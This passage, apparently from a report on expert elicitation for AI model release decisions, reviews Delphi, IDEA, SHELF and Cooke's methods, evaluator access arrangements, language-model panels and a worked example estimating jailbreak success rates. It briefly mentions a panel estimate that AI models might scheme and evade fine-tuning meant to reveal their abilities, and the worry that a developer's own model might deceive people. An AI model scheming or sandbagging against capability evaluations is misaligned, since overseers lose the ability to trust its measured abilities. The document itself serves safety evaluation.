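Another of the institute's results is somewhat stronger evidence. The institute scored all 77 participants on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. A random 15 of the 77 would include none of the 17 virologists only about 1.5% of the time, so the virologists probably did do worse on this trial. But it was one trial with a low result, so people who habitually give low numbers would have done well with or without insight, and the virologists would have looked best if 35% of the novices had succeeded.

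Choosing only the best forecasters of the trial would also have done little to reduce disagreement about the risk of a catastrophe. The institute asked the same people how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 15 best forecasters of the trial, the median was 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventy-fold range.

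Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning the results of the trial and seeing one another's forecasts. On the risk of an outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast for the group with language models was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%.

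The institute interprets this as growing consensus, and in part it must be, because everyone had learned the same new fact. But the design can't separate the effect of that fact from the effect of seeing what others thought. The narrow range for 2026 also looks bold, because it rests heavily on one result from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the same people expected success rates to rise as models improved.

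A release panel must estimate how often outsiders will succeed at something a specialist finds easy, which is similar to the problem the virologists got wrong. It needs specialists to explain the attacks, and people with a forecasting record to ask how often such things have worked before. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to appoint only jailbreak specialists, or to give forecasters more weight because of a single trial.

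### Confidential evidence

Much of what reviewers need to know about a model's safeguards is secret. A list of jailbreaks that still work would help criminals, and details of how a company trains its models would help competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cites both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

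In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto, although it had one in METR's review of the staff survey.

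Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

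OpenAI's November agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff they may talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

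If one reviewer has read the logs of failed attacks and another has not, nobody can tell whether their numerical estimates differ because of the logs or because of their judgment. The facilitator should therefore give everyone the same evidence file, even if that means leaving out something only one reviewer is cleared to see. Each reviewer can then name the missing document that would most change their estimate.

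Withholding evidence should also make it harder for a developer to meet the limit. A reviewer who cannot see how the filters performed ought to give a wider range, and in the invented case a wider range usually means a higher chance that more than 5% of the sealed requests will succeed. This gives the developer a reason to share its evidence.

Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This seems fairly harmless if it applies only to individuals, but a rule covering whole organisations would bar METR from working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and few other organisations have METR's experience.

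### Reviewers with a stake in the outcome

The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on their findings. Anthropic has a similar list, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose work Anthropic will fund directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may well be too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could meet Anthropic's test. It appears to fail the Forum's, because a joint business group is hard to describe as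 insignificant business. The Forum's rule is better for a panel, because a reviewer can be influenced by a contract they want to keep even if they don't need it to survive.

Experts can have a reputational stake as well as a financial one. A researcher who has publicly demanded a halt to AI development would be embarrassed to find a new model's safeguards excellent, and one who has spent years calling such fears exaggerated would be embarrassed to find them inadequate. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand the subject, since many of them have worked for an AI company, taken money from one or campaigned on the issue.

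A facilitator can manage most conflicts of interest by separating information from estimates. The developer's engineers brief the panel and answer questions but do not estimate. Reviewers with public positions stay on the panel and disclose them. Test questions, which later show whose estimates were accurate, give limited protection because a reviewer with a motive to slant the answer can be honest on twenty questions that affect nobody and then slant the one that decides the release.

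### Panels made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz, computer scientists at a German research centre for information security, have built a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. The organiser supplies a question and a file of evidence to five copies of a model. Each copy is also given a different persona, a written description of the expert it should imitate. For cybersecurity, the personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

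In the first round each copy, in its persona, gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason without seeing the others' answers. A language model acting as mediator then summarises the figures and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who gave them. Each copy reads the summary and revises its estimate. After the last round the organiser takes the mean of the estimates, or the median if they are skewed.

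Lorenz and Fritz tested such estimates on three public benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result, gave the panel the others and asked for the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

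The ranges were much worse than the estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for ranges at a fixed probability, and they warn against treating the ranges as calibrated. Still, a calibrated range from 5% to 95% should contain the true value nine times in ten. A release limit like the one in the invented case depends on the upper end of the range, where the panel's answers are least trustworthy.

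Two details of the experiment also weaken the headline figures. First, the benchmark test used a single round and no mediator, so it shows that averaging five personas can work but provides no evidence about the Delphi part. Second, the panel did badly when Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names. The correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks, and describing the benchmark without naming the agents barely helped. The models evidently relied on what they already knew about well-known AI systems, and a system awaiting release has no public reputation for them to draw on. On one benchmark, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the evidence file, as a company's newest model often is.

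Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's, and Claude Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from the same panel's. The gap was larger in the sea-level study. For 2050 under strong warming, both models put the ice sheets' contribution at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120, and nobody yet knows which estimate is closer.

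An earlier model-run Delphi, by Barrett and colleagues, dealt directly with safety cases. The group, which also scored the seven-part fragment of a cyber safety case, set up 50 simulated experts. All were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and they shared 40 job descriptions, from economist to futurist. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, fell below 10 points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds. This rule is doubtful because an expert's answers may stay steady only because it ignores the others.

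They checked the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all posted after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, whose probabilities were more extreme. But calibration alone is a weak test, as the commuter's bus rides showed.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about the safety case was to be justified. The estimates for seven were between 62% and 73%, although these doubts concerned matters as different as undisclosed attacks, biased evaluators and executives' reluctance to shut a system down. The similarity may mean that the panel had little to go on beyond a sense that problems are likely. The panel gave 19% to the eighth doubt, that AI models might scheme and evade the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities.

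An organiser could give more weight to models that prove more reliable, as Cooke's classical model does with human experts. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test them. Their rule is simpler than Cooke's: it bases each model's weight on how much probability the model assigned to the right answers, and it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

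With three strong models, weighting made little difference on MMLU, where a plain majority vote got 94.19% right and the weighted panel got 94.04%. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel got 87.78% on MMLU-Pro and a simple average got 83.81%, but the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 87.97%. Weighting helped most when Zheng and Zhang added deliberately unreliable members. In one test, some members were reliable except in economics, where they were confidently wrong. On economics questions, the simple average fell to 67.41%, while the weighted panel got 88.89%.

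Scoring protects a panel against bad members, provided the test questions resemble the real ones. Zheng and Zhang's test questions did, because both sets came from the same exam.

### Whether language models can replace the reviewers

Speed is the best argument for using language models. A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and Lorenz and Fritz add that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait that long each time. A developer can also rerun a panel of language models whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations published after the original sea-level study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. If someone publishes a new jailbreak a week before release, a human panel might not be able to meet again in time. However, a standing panel of people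 who already know the procedure could finish in much less than three months, which would reduce the models' advantage.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. In the repeat of a SaferAI study on ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the average by 3 points or less. Much of the apparent variety in such a panel therefore has little effect on its estimates. If the errors of copies of one model have a correlation of 0.9, fifty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent reviewers under the formula for panel size.

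Mixing models from several companies helps, but they can still make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who pay ($550,000). The panel was supposed to start from the average payment, but four of the five personas in both the GPT-5.1 panel and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel started from the product of the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the written reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, the gap from the human estimates mostly disappeared. They could do this only because they had human estimates to compare with.

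Benchmarks are also a poor stand-in for safeguards. A hacking benchmark measures what an AI agent can do on a fixed set of tasks, while a safeguard faces people who change their methods when one fails and tell one another when one works. Predicting benchmark results well is therefore no evidence that someone can predict how well a safeguard will work. A fairer test would ask the panel to estimate the results of past attempts to break safeguards without seeing those results first.

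Finally, the developer might use its own model. But the developer trains that model, writes its instructions and can rerun it until it gets a convenient figure. Such a model does not always favour the company, as Claude's comments on Anthropic's draft risk report showed, but its estimates are worth very little if reviewers are trying to establish whether the company's models deceive people.

Outside reviewers face a version of this problem too. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report, quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

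Using another company's model would avoid the conflict of interest but might mean sending confidential evidence to a competitor. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could avoid both problems because the facilitator could run them on a computer inside the developer's offices. Two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading commercial models in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. The facilitator would fix the instructions and the number of runs in advance.

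For now, language models are most useful for finding ambiguities in the questions before the human reviewers start. The facilitator can also record the models' estimates, but should keep them out of the panel's average until the models have answered the same test questions about safeguards as the human reviewers.

### The invented panel

In the invented case, reviewer A finds jailbreaks for a living. Reviewer B is a forecaster with a strong record and no background in AI. Reviewer C spent ten years fighting spam and fraud for an email provider, and knows how quickly defenders repair a filter and how quickly attackers get around the repair. None of them has a financial tie to the developer, but A has disclosed writing a newspaper article that called for tougher safety rules. A real panel would have about ten members. This example uses three to keep the arithmetic short.

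All three receive the same evidence file. The developer's head of safeguards gives no estimates but answers their questions in writing, so that everyone gets the same answers. Before sending out the question, the facilitator tried a draft on two open-weight models. Several of the models' personas took "share of the 400 sealed requests" to mean the share of attempts that succeed, so the final question counts each request only once.

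## Rounds of estimates and discussion: Delphi, IDEA and facilitated consensus

Reviewers A, B and C each have the question and the evidence file. If the facilitator only collects one estimate from each of them, each estimate will leave out much of what the others know. A has seen jailbreaks that the developer's testers may never have tried, and C knows how long a company takes to repair a filter, but neither has told the other. If the three discuss the question, though, B may defer to whoever sounds most certain, and the panel's estimate will reflect only that person's view. Delphi, IDEA and a method called SHELF all try to let reviewers learn from one another without this deference.

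### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American institute that then worked mainly on defence, devised Delphi in the late 1940s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published the best-known early trial in 1963, about ten years after they ran it. Seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end of the fifth questionnaire the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. Because no such attack took place, nobody knows whether the later answers were more accurate.

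A Delphi panel of people follows the same steps as Lorenz and Fritz's panel of language models. Reviewers privately give estimates with reasons, the facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the reviewers revise their estimates. The panel repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule. Because the reviewers never meet, everything they learn from one another passes through the facilitator. *The Delphi method*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, points out that this makes the facilitator responsible for passing on important information. If a summary leaves out the one good argument for a high estimate, everyone's revised estimates will be worse.

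The simplest stopping rule fixes the number of rounds beforehand. Some organisers instead stop when the answers are close enough together, as Barrett and colleagues did with their simulated experts. This is risky because it makes agreement the goal, and a facilitator who wants to finish will be tempted to push for it. It is safer to stop when the answers no longer change. By then the panel may have settled into two camps, one at 2% and the other at 15%, and a release committee should be told about that split.

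### Does Delphi make estimates more accurate?

Researchers need questions with known answers to test Delphi. In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments with university students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Students guessing at half-remembered facts are very different from specialists judging a new system, but the experiments did show that discussion can make estimates worse.

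Rowe and Wright reviewed the existing studies in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that talked freely, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. If Delphi made no difference, it would be more accurate in at least 12 of 14 untied studies less than 1% of the time, and in at least five of six about 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats free discussion is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats a plain average. These counts also don't show how large the gains were.

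Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from what its inventors had in mind, which makes it hard to generalise about Delphi. Armstrong (1999), who introduced their exchange with Ayton, Ferrell and Stewart, stressed that few studies had checked Delphi against true answers and that these often left out the conditions under which the panel worked. This made it hard to tell which parts of the procedure produced the accuracy.

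The source of Delphi's gain matters to a facilitator with two weeks and a busy panel. If the gain comes mostly from reading other people's reasons, one round of feedback may be enough, and the facilitator should put the effort into summarizing those reasons well. If it comes from anonymity, a video call could remove it. An older book, *Delphi Critique*, concluded that conventional Delphi studies failed to meet professional standards for sampling, reliability and validity. A panel on AI safeguards could meet some of those standards, for example by choosing its members openly, but it can't show that its estimates are accurate without questions whose answers can be checked.

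### IDEA and its four-step question

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the reviewers talk to one another between rounds. In the first step, "investigate", each reviewer studies the question and answers it alone. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials of rare-disease treatments, recommends that an analyst then plot each expert's estimates without names, so that nobody gives an estimate extra credit because a senior colleague made it. The reviewers then discuss the plots and estimate again in private.

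In the discussion, reviewers are meant to uncover different readings of the question, share evidence and test arguments. They need not agree at the end. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure.

IDEA also changes the question. For each quantity, a reviewer answers four questions in order:

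1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Thinking about the lowest and highest values first makes reviewers look for reasons the answer might be surprisingly low or high. The last question lets reviewers choose a range they find natural and then say how confident they are in it, which most people find easier than working out their own 95% point.

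The resulting ranges are not comparable until the facilitator rescales them. Suppose two reviewers both say that between 1% and 6% of the sealed requests will succeed, with a best guess of 3%. One is 90% confident in the range and the other only 70%. To convert the second range to 90% confidence, the usual rule stretches each side of it in proportion:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / stated confidence

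new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / stated confidence

The lower bound becomes 3 − 2 × 90/70, or 0.4%, and the upper bound becomes 3 + 3 × 90/70, or 6.9%. If the reviewer had been only 50% confident, the lower bound would be −0.6%, which is impossible, so the facilitator would have to set it to zero.

The rule is simple but probably widens the range too little. Most people consider values less likely the more extreme they are, so each extra point of confidence requires a larger extension than the last. If the upper half of the reviewer's uncertainty followed a bell curve, going from 70% to 90% confidence would multiply its width by 1.59 instead of 1.29, putting the upper end at 7.8% instead of 6.9%. Starting from 50%, the upper end would be 10.3% instead of 8.4%. The rule therefore understates the upper end most for reviewers who state the least confidence, and a release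 limit like the invented one depends on the upper end. SaferAI avoids the problem by fitting a curve to each expert's best guess, range and stated confidence.

A facilitator can also easily mistake a reviewer's best guess for a median. According to Murray and colleagues, studies have found that people asked for a central value tend to give the one they think most likely. For a jailbreak rate that is probably low but could be very high, the most likely value lies below the median. Recording best guesses as medians would therefore make the safeguards look better than the reviewers believe they are. This is one reason the invented panel gives 5/50/95 estimates directly.

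### Tests of IDEA

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 58 participants and 13 questions about natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Participants held on to most of their first best guesses, changing an average of three of the 13 after the discussion, along with seven of the ranges. Two-thirds of the changed best guesses moved closer to the truth. They found little sign of groupthink and no clear advantage in asking more than five to nine people, which is close to the group size suggested by the formula for overlapping errors.

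A later study asked groups to predict whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that 80% of participants moved towards the right answer after feedback and discussion, compared with 67% in the study by Hemming and colleagues. The replication study's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Hemming's participants made larger changes when they moved towards the right answer than when they moved away from it, but in the replication study the average sizes of the two kinds of change differed by only about two percentage points.

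The same paper cites research suggesting that discussion helps small, independent groups. It also seems to help groups whose more accurate members are also the more confident ones, because those members have more influence on the rest. Nobody knows whether the more accurate experts on AI safeguards are also the more confident ones. In the laboratory trial with novices, the virologists knew the work best but made the worst forecasts, so a discussion in which the others deferred to them would have made the panel's forecasts less accurate.

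IDEA's record is encouraging, but it comes from questions on topics such as wildlife and replication studies. A team discussing a jailbreak rate may do better or worse.

### SHELF and the impartial observer

IDEA leaves the reviewers with separate estimates and combines them by arithmetic. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* contrasts this with behavioural combination, in which the group itself arrives at a single answer. The best-developed behavioural procedure is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley created at the University of Sheffield.

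A SHELF workshop also starts with private judgments. Each expert writes down the limits of what is plausible, then a median, then the quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's figures and shows all the curves to the group, and the experts explain why theirs differ. They then have to agree on one curve. They will rarely come to hold the same belief, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and listening to the discussion.

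If one specialist thinks about 4% of the requests will succeed and another thinks fewer than 1% will, neither has to give way. They may agree that an observer would find each partly convincing and choose a median near 2% with a long upper tail. The facilitator fits a curve to that description and tells the group what it implies, for example a one-in-eight chance that more than 5% will succeed. If the group finds that chance too high or too low, it adjusts the curve until everyone accepts it.

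SHELF lets the group discount an estimate that discussion has shown to rest on a misunderstanding, whereas an average would still count it. Asking what an impartial observer would believe also lets people agree without losing face. But the group settles on its final judgment aloud and without anonymity, so the most persistent speaker can shape it. Much also depends on whether the facilitator notices when a quiet member has stopped objecting without changing their mind. The belief the group attributes to the observer may be only a compromise between its members' views.

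For a dispute over whether to release a model, IDEA seems the better choice, because the release committee needs to see how far apart the reviewers are and a single agreed curve hides that. Private final estimates also leave a record of who said what, which the facilitator can later compare with the result. SHELF suits a panel whose members have no public positions and mainly need to learn what the others know. The American nuclear industry grades its expert panels by thoroughness, and at the most demanding levels it uses an idea similar to SHELF's, asking the experts to represent the views of the informed technical community.

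### Two SaferAI panels on cyberattack

SaferAI has used IDEA at least twice with human experts. In the earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company if it had an AI model of a given ability. The study defined that ability by the hardest task the AI model could solve, as SaferAI's later risk model did. It used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that lists the fastest human team's time for each one. For these five, the times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

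Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven finished. They met online in two groups for two hours. For each task, they spent seven and a half minutes reading and estimating, five discussing, and two and a half revising. The organisers told them that professional forecasters had earlier put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

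The organisers discarded two experts' answers after conversations following the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The discussion was supposed to catch such misreadings, but five minutes per task was evidently not enough. Leaving out people who misread a question is reasonable, but if the organisers check only the odd answers, it has the same weakness as Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey. A facilitator can avoid this by asking every reviewer to restate the question in their own words before the first estimate.

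SaferAI's later panel considered a whole attack, in which a small criminal gang breaks into a medium-sized company, copies its files, encrypts them and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason. To reduce the work, SaferAI left out any factor whose probability without AI was already 85% or more. The experts worked in their own time, met once online in a discussion led by superforecasters, and then estimated again.

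The discussion brought out facts that no benchmark contains. One expert pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted, since LockBit, a well-known gang, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Better AI does not help with that. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought it would, because earlier models had improved at everything together. Others replied that developers now train models more heavily on technical tasks, so a model that programs well may no longer negotiate well. Negotiation was among the steps on which the experts' probabilities differed most.

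Some answers were hard to explain. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI had made the criminals much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. A facilitator could catch both problems by using software that prompts reviewers to confirm any answer below the baseline or any row of identical answers.

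Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, as they would if they took disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong. The correlation between the two, calculated for each expert, ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement and others hardly did. The correlation measures how an expert responds to the group's views, and it can mislead. An expert who was alone in being right, and knew it, would score badly, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

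When SaferAI combined the answers into a distribution of total yearly losses, the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution because a few possible losses were very large. A committee that saw only the mean would think the panel expected losses that most members had put at the high end of their estimates.

### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent Delphi on AI, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In three monthly rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example,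 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymized written reasons.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10% of reaching the catastrophic level if companies and governments carried on as before. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. It fell to about 12% when the experts instead imagined that organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

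A release committee should not read that drop as the value of safeguards. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of those efforts short because a more specific one might have anchored people on numbers with no clear meaning, and they accept that different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The scale also had a gap, since a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Most importantly, nobody scored these experts on questions with known answers, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

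The study's findings about agreement are more useful. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. In the vulnerability ratings, 81% of the results with a median of "extremely vulnerable" passed this test, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, because everyone who would have gone higher than 5 had to choose 5.

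They also separated the remaining disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, which are mostly factual and could be settled by better evidence, from those about who ought to be responsible, which depend on values and would not be settled by more rounds. The experts still differed sharply on the most extreme outcomes after three rounds, and reporting that is more honest than forcing an average. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

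### When agreement is false

Reviewers' estimates usually move closer together from one round to the next. Organisers are tempted to report this as a success, but it shows only that the reviewers agree more. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* presents an IDEA study of how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses. Under the heading "Technical Validation", it reports that the standard error of the experts' scores fell after discussion for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. The researchers had expected some narrowing because the discussion cleared up different readings of the questions, and to that extent it is a good sign.

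Discussion can bring reviewers' estimates closer together while making their average less accurate. In an invented example, three reviewers estimate a jailbreak rate at 2%, 4% and 9%, and the true rate is 8%. Their average is 5%, three percentage points too low. After a discussion, the reviewer at 9% gives in to the others and says 5%, the one at 2% moves up to 3%, and the one at 4% does not change. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from seven points to two, but the average is now 4%, four points too low.

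The arithmetic behind this holds for any group:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Before the discussion, the reviewers' squared errors were 36, 16 and 1, which average 17.7. Subtracting the variance of their estimates, 8.7, gives 9, the squared error of the panel's average, which was three points off. After the discussion, the reviewers' squared errors averaged 16.7 and the variance was 0.7, so the squared error of the panel's average rose to 16. The reviewers improved on average, but the panel's average got worse because the variance fell by more than their mean squared error did. A discussion improves the panel's average only when the mean squared error falls by more than the variance, so it isn't enough to know that two-thirds of the changes in an IDEA study went in the right direction.

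Estimates converge for bad reasons as well as good ones. The most familiar bad reason is deference to rank. Plotting estimates without names protects a junior reviewer from the influence of a famous one only until the famous reviewer says aloud that the 2% estimate is theirs and explains why. The facilitator can reduce this influence by reading out the arguments for each estimate before anyone speaks, or by asking the least senior member to speak first.

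A shared employer has a similar effect, since colleagues have often argued the matter out already and may not want to contradict each other in front of outsiders. In the malware study, SaferAI put people from the same organisation into different groups. The two groups had the same data and followed the same steps, but their estimates were far apart. SaferAI would have missed this difference if it had run only one group. A facilitator with ten reviewers could do the same by running two groups of five and comparing their results before combining them.

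Fatigue is harder to see. A tired expert on the fortieth of 50 estimates, with the group's median on the screen, can finish quickly by typing the median. SaferAI spread its rounds over weeks partly to prevent this. Saeri and colleagues had the survey fill in each expert's earlier answers, which saves effort but makes it easy to leave them unchanged, so answers could look settled when experts had only stopped thinking about them. Experts also drop out, and 58 of the 272 did not complete all three rounds. If those who disagree most leave, the spread of estimates shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind.

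A facilitator can ask reviewers to explain each changed estimate in one sentence. "I had not realised that the accounts can be closed" is a good reason, but "I was an outlier" is usually a bad one, unless the reviewer also had grounds to think the others knew more. The facilitator should publish both rounds of estimates with the reasons, so that the committee can judge whether the panel learned something or merely conformed.

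### The worked case: two rounds

The hypothetical panel uses IDEA, and each reviewer estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The facilitator also asks each reviewer for the probability that more than 5% of the sealed requests (20 requests) will succeed, because it can't always be worked out from the three percentiles.

| | First estimate (5/50/95) | Chance of more than 5% | Second estimate (5/50/95) | Chance of more than 5% |
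|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 4%, 8.5% | 40% | 1%, 3%, 7.5% | 30% |
| B | 0.25%, 1%, 5.5% | 10% | 0.25%, 1%, 5.75% | 12% |
| C | 0.25%, 0.75%, 2% | 1% | 0.25%, 0.75%, 2% | 1% |

For A and B, the facilitator can check the stated chance against the three values. A's second estimate puts 45% of the probability between 3% and 7.5%. If A spreads it evenly, five-ninths of it lies above 5%, which is 25% of the total probability. Adding the 5% above A's top value gives a 30% chance of exceeding 5%.

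The facilitator shows the first estimates without names, but with only three reviewers, everyone can guess whose is whose. A explains that a jailbreak that works on one request often works on dozens. C replies that the outside testers hold ordinary accounts, which the developer's monitoring closes after a run of suspicious messages. A had been thinking of paid testing jobs, where the client leaves the account open, and so lowers the estimate. B had assumed that successes would come one at a time. If they come in batches, a total above 20 is more likely than B had thought, though B's median stays the same.

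C does not change the estimate. A objects that a request counts even if the trick works for only one morning, so quick repairs help less than C may think. C answers that the estimate already accounts for this, because very few tricks will get past the filters. C may understand filters better than the other two, or may trust them too much. The discussion can't settle which, and the facilitator should not press C to move closer to the others.

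The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has narrowed from 39 percentage points to 29. Both reviewers who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the others' numbers, so some of the narrowing probably comes from better information. The facilitator stops after two rounds, as announced in advance, with A's and B's estimates above the committee's 10% limit and C's far below it.

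## Scoring reviewers on questions with known answers: Cooke's classical model

Discussion could not show whether reviewer C understands filters better than the others or trusts them too much, but C's record on similar questions might. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for collecting and using such records, which he described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each reviewer answers test questions whose answers are known, and a formula turns the results into that reviewer's weight in the final estimate. Cooke called this the classical model by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, which uses p-values.

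### Sorting the answers into four ranges

Good test questions come from the reviewers' own field and take some effort to find. In the invented case, one question concerns an older model that an outside laboratory once tested with 500 prohibited requests. The facilitator has the unpublished results and asks how many of the requests the model answered. Each reviewer gives a 5/50/95 estimate alone. The true figure is 75.

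| | 5% value | 50% value | 95% value | Where 75 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 60 | 84 | Between the 50% and 95% values |
| B | 10 | 40 | 110 | Between the 50% and 95% values |
| C | 60 | 66 | 72 | Above the 95% value |

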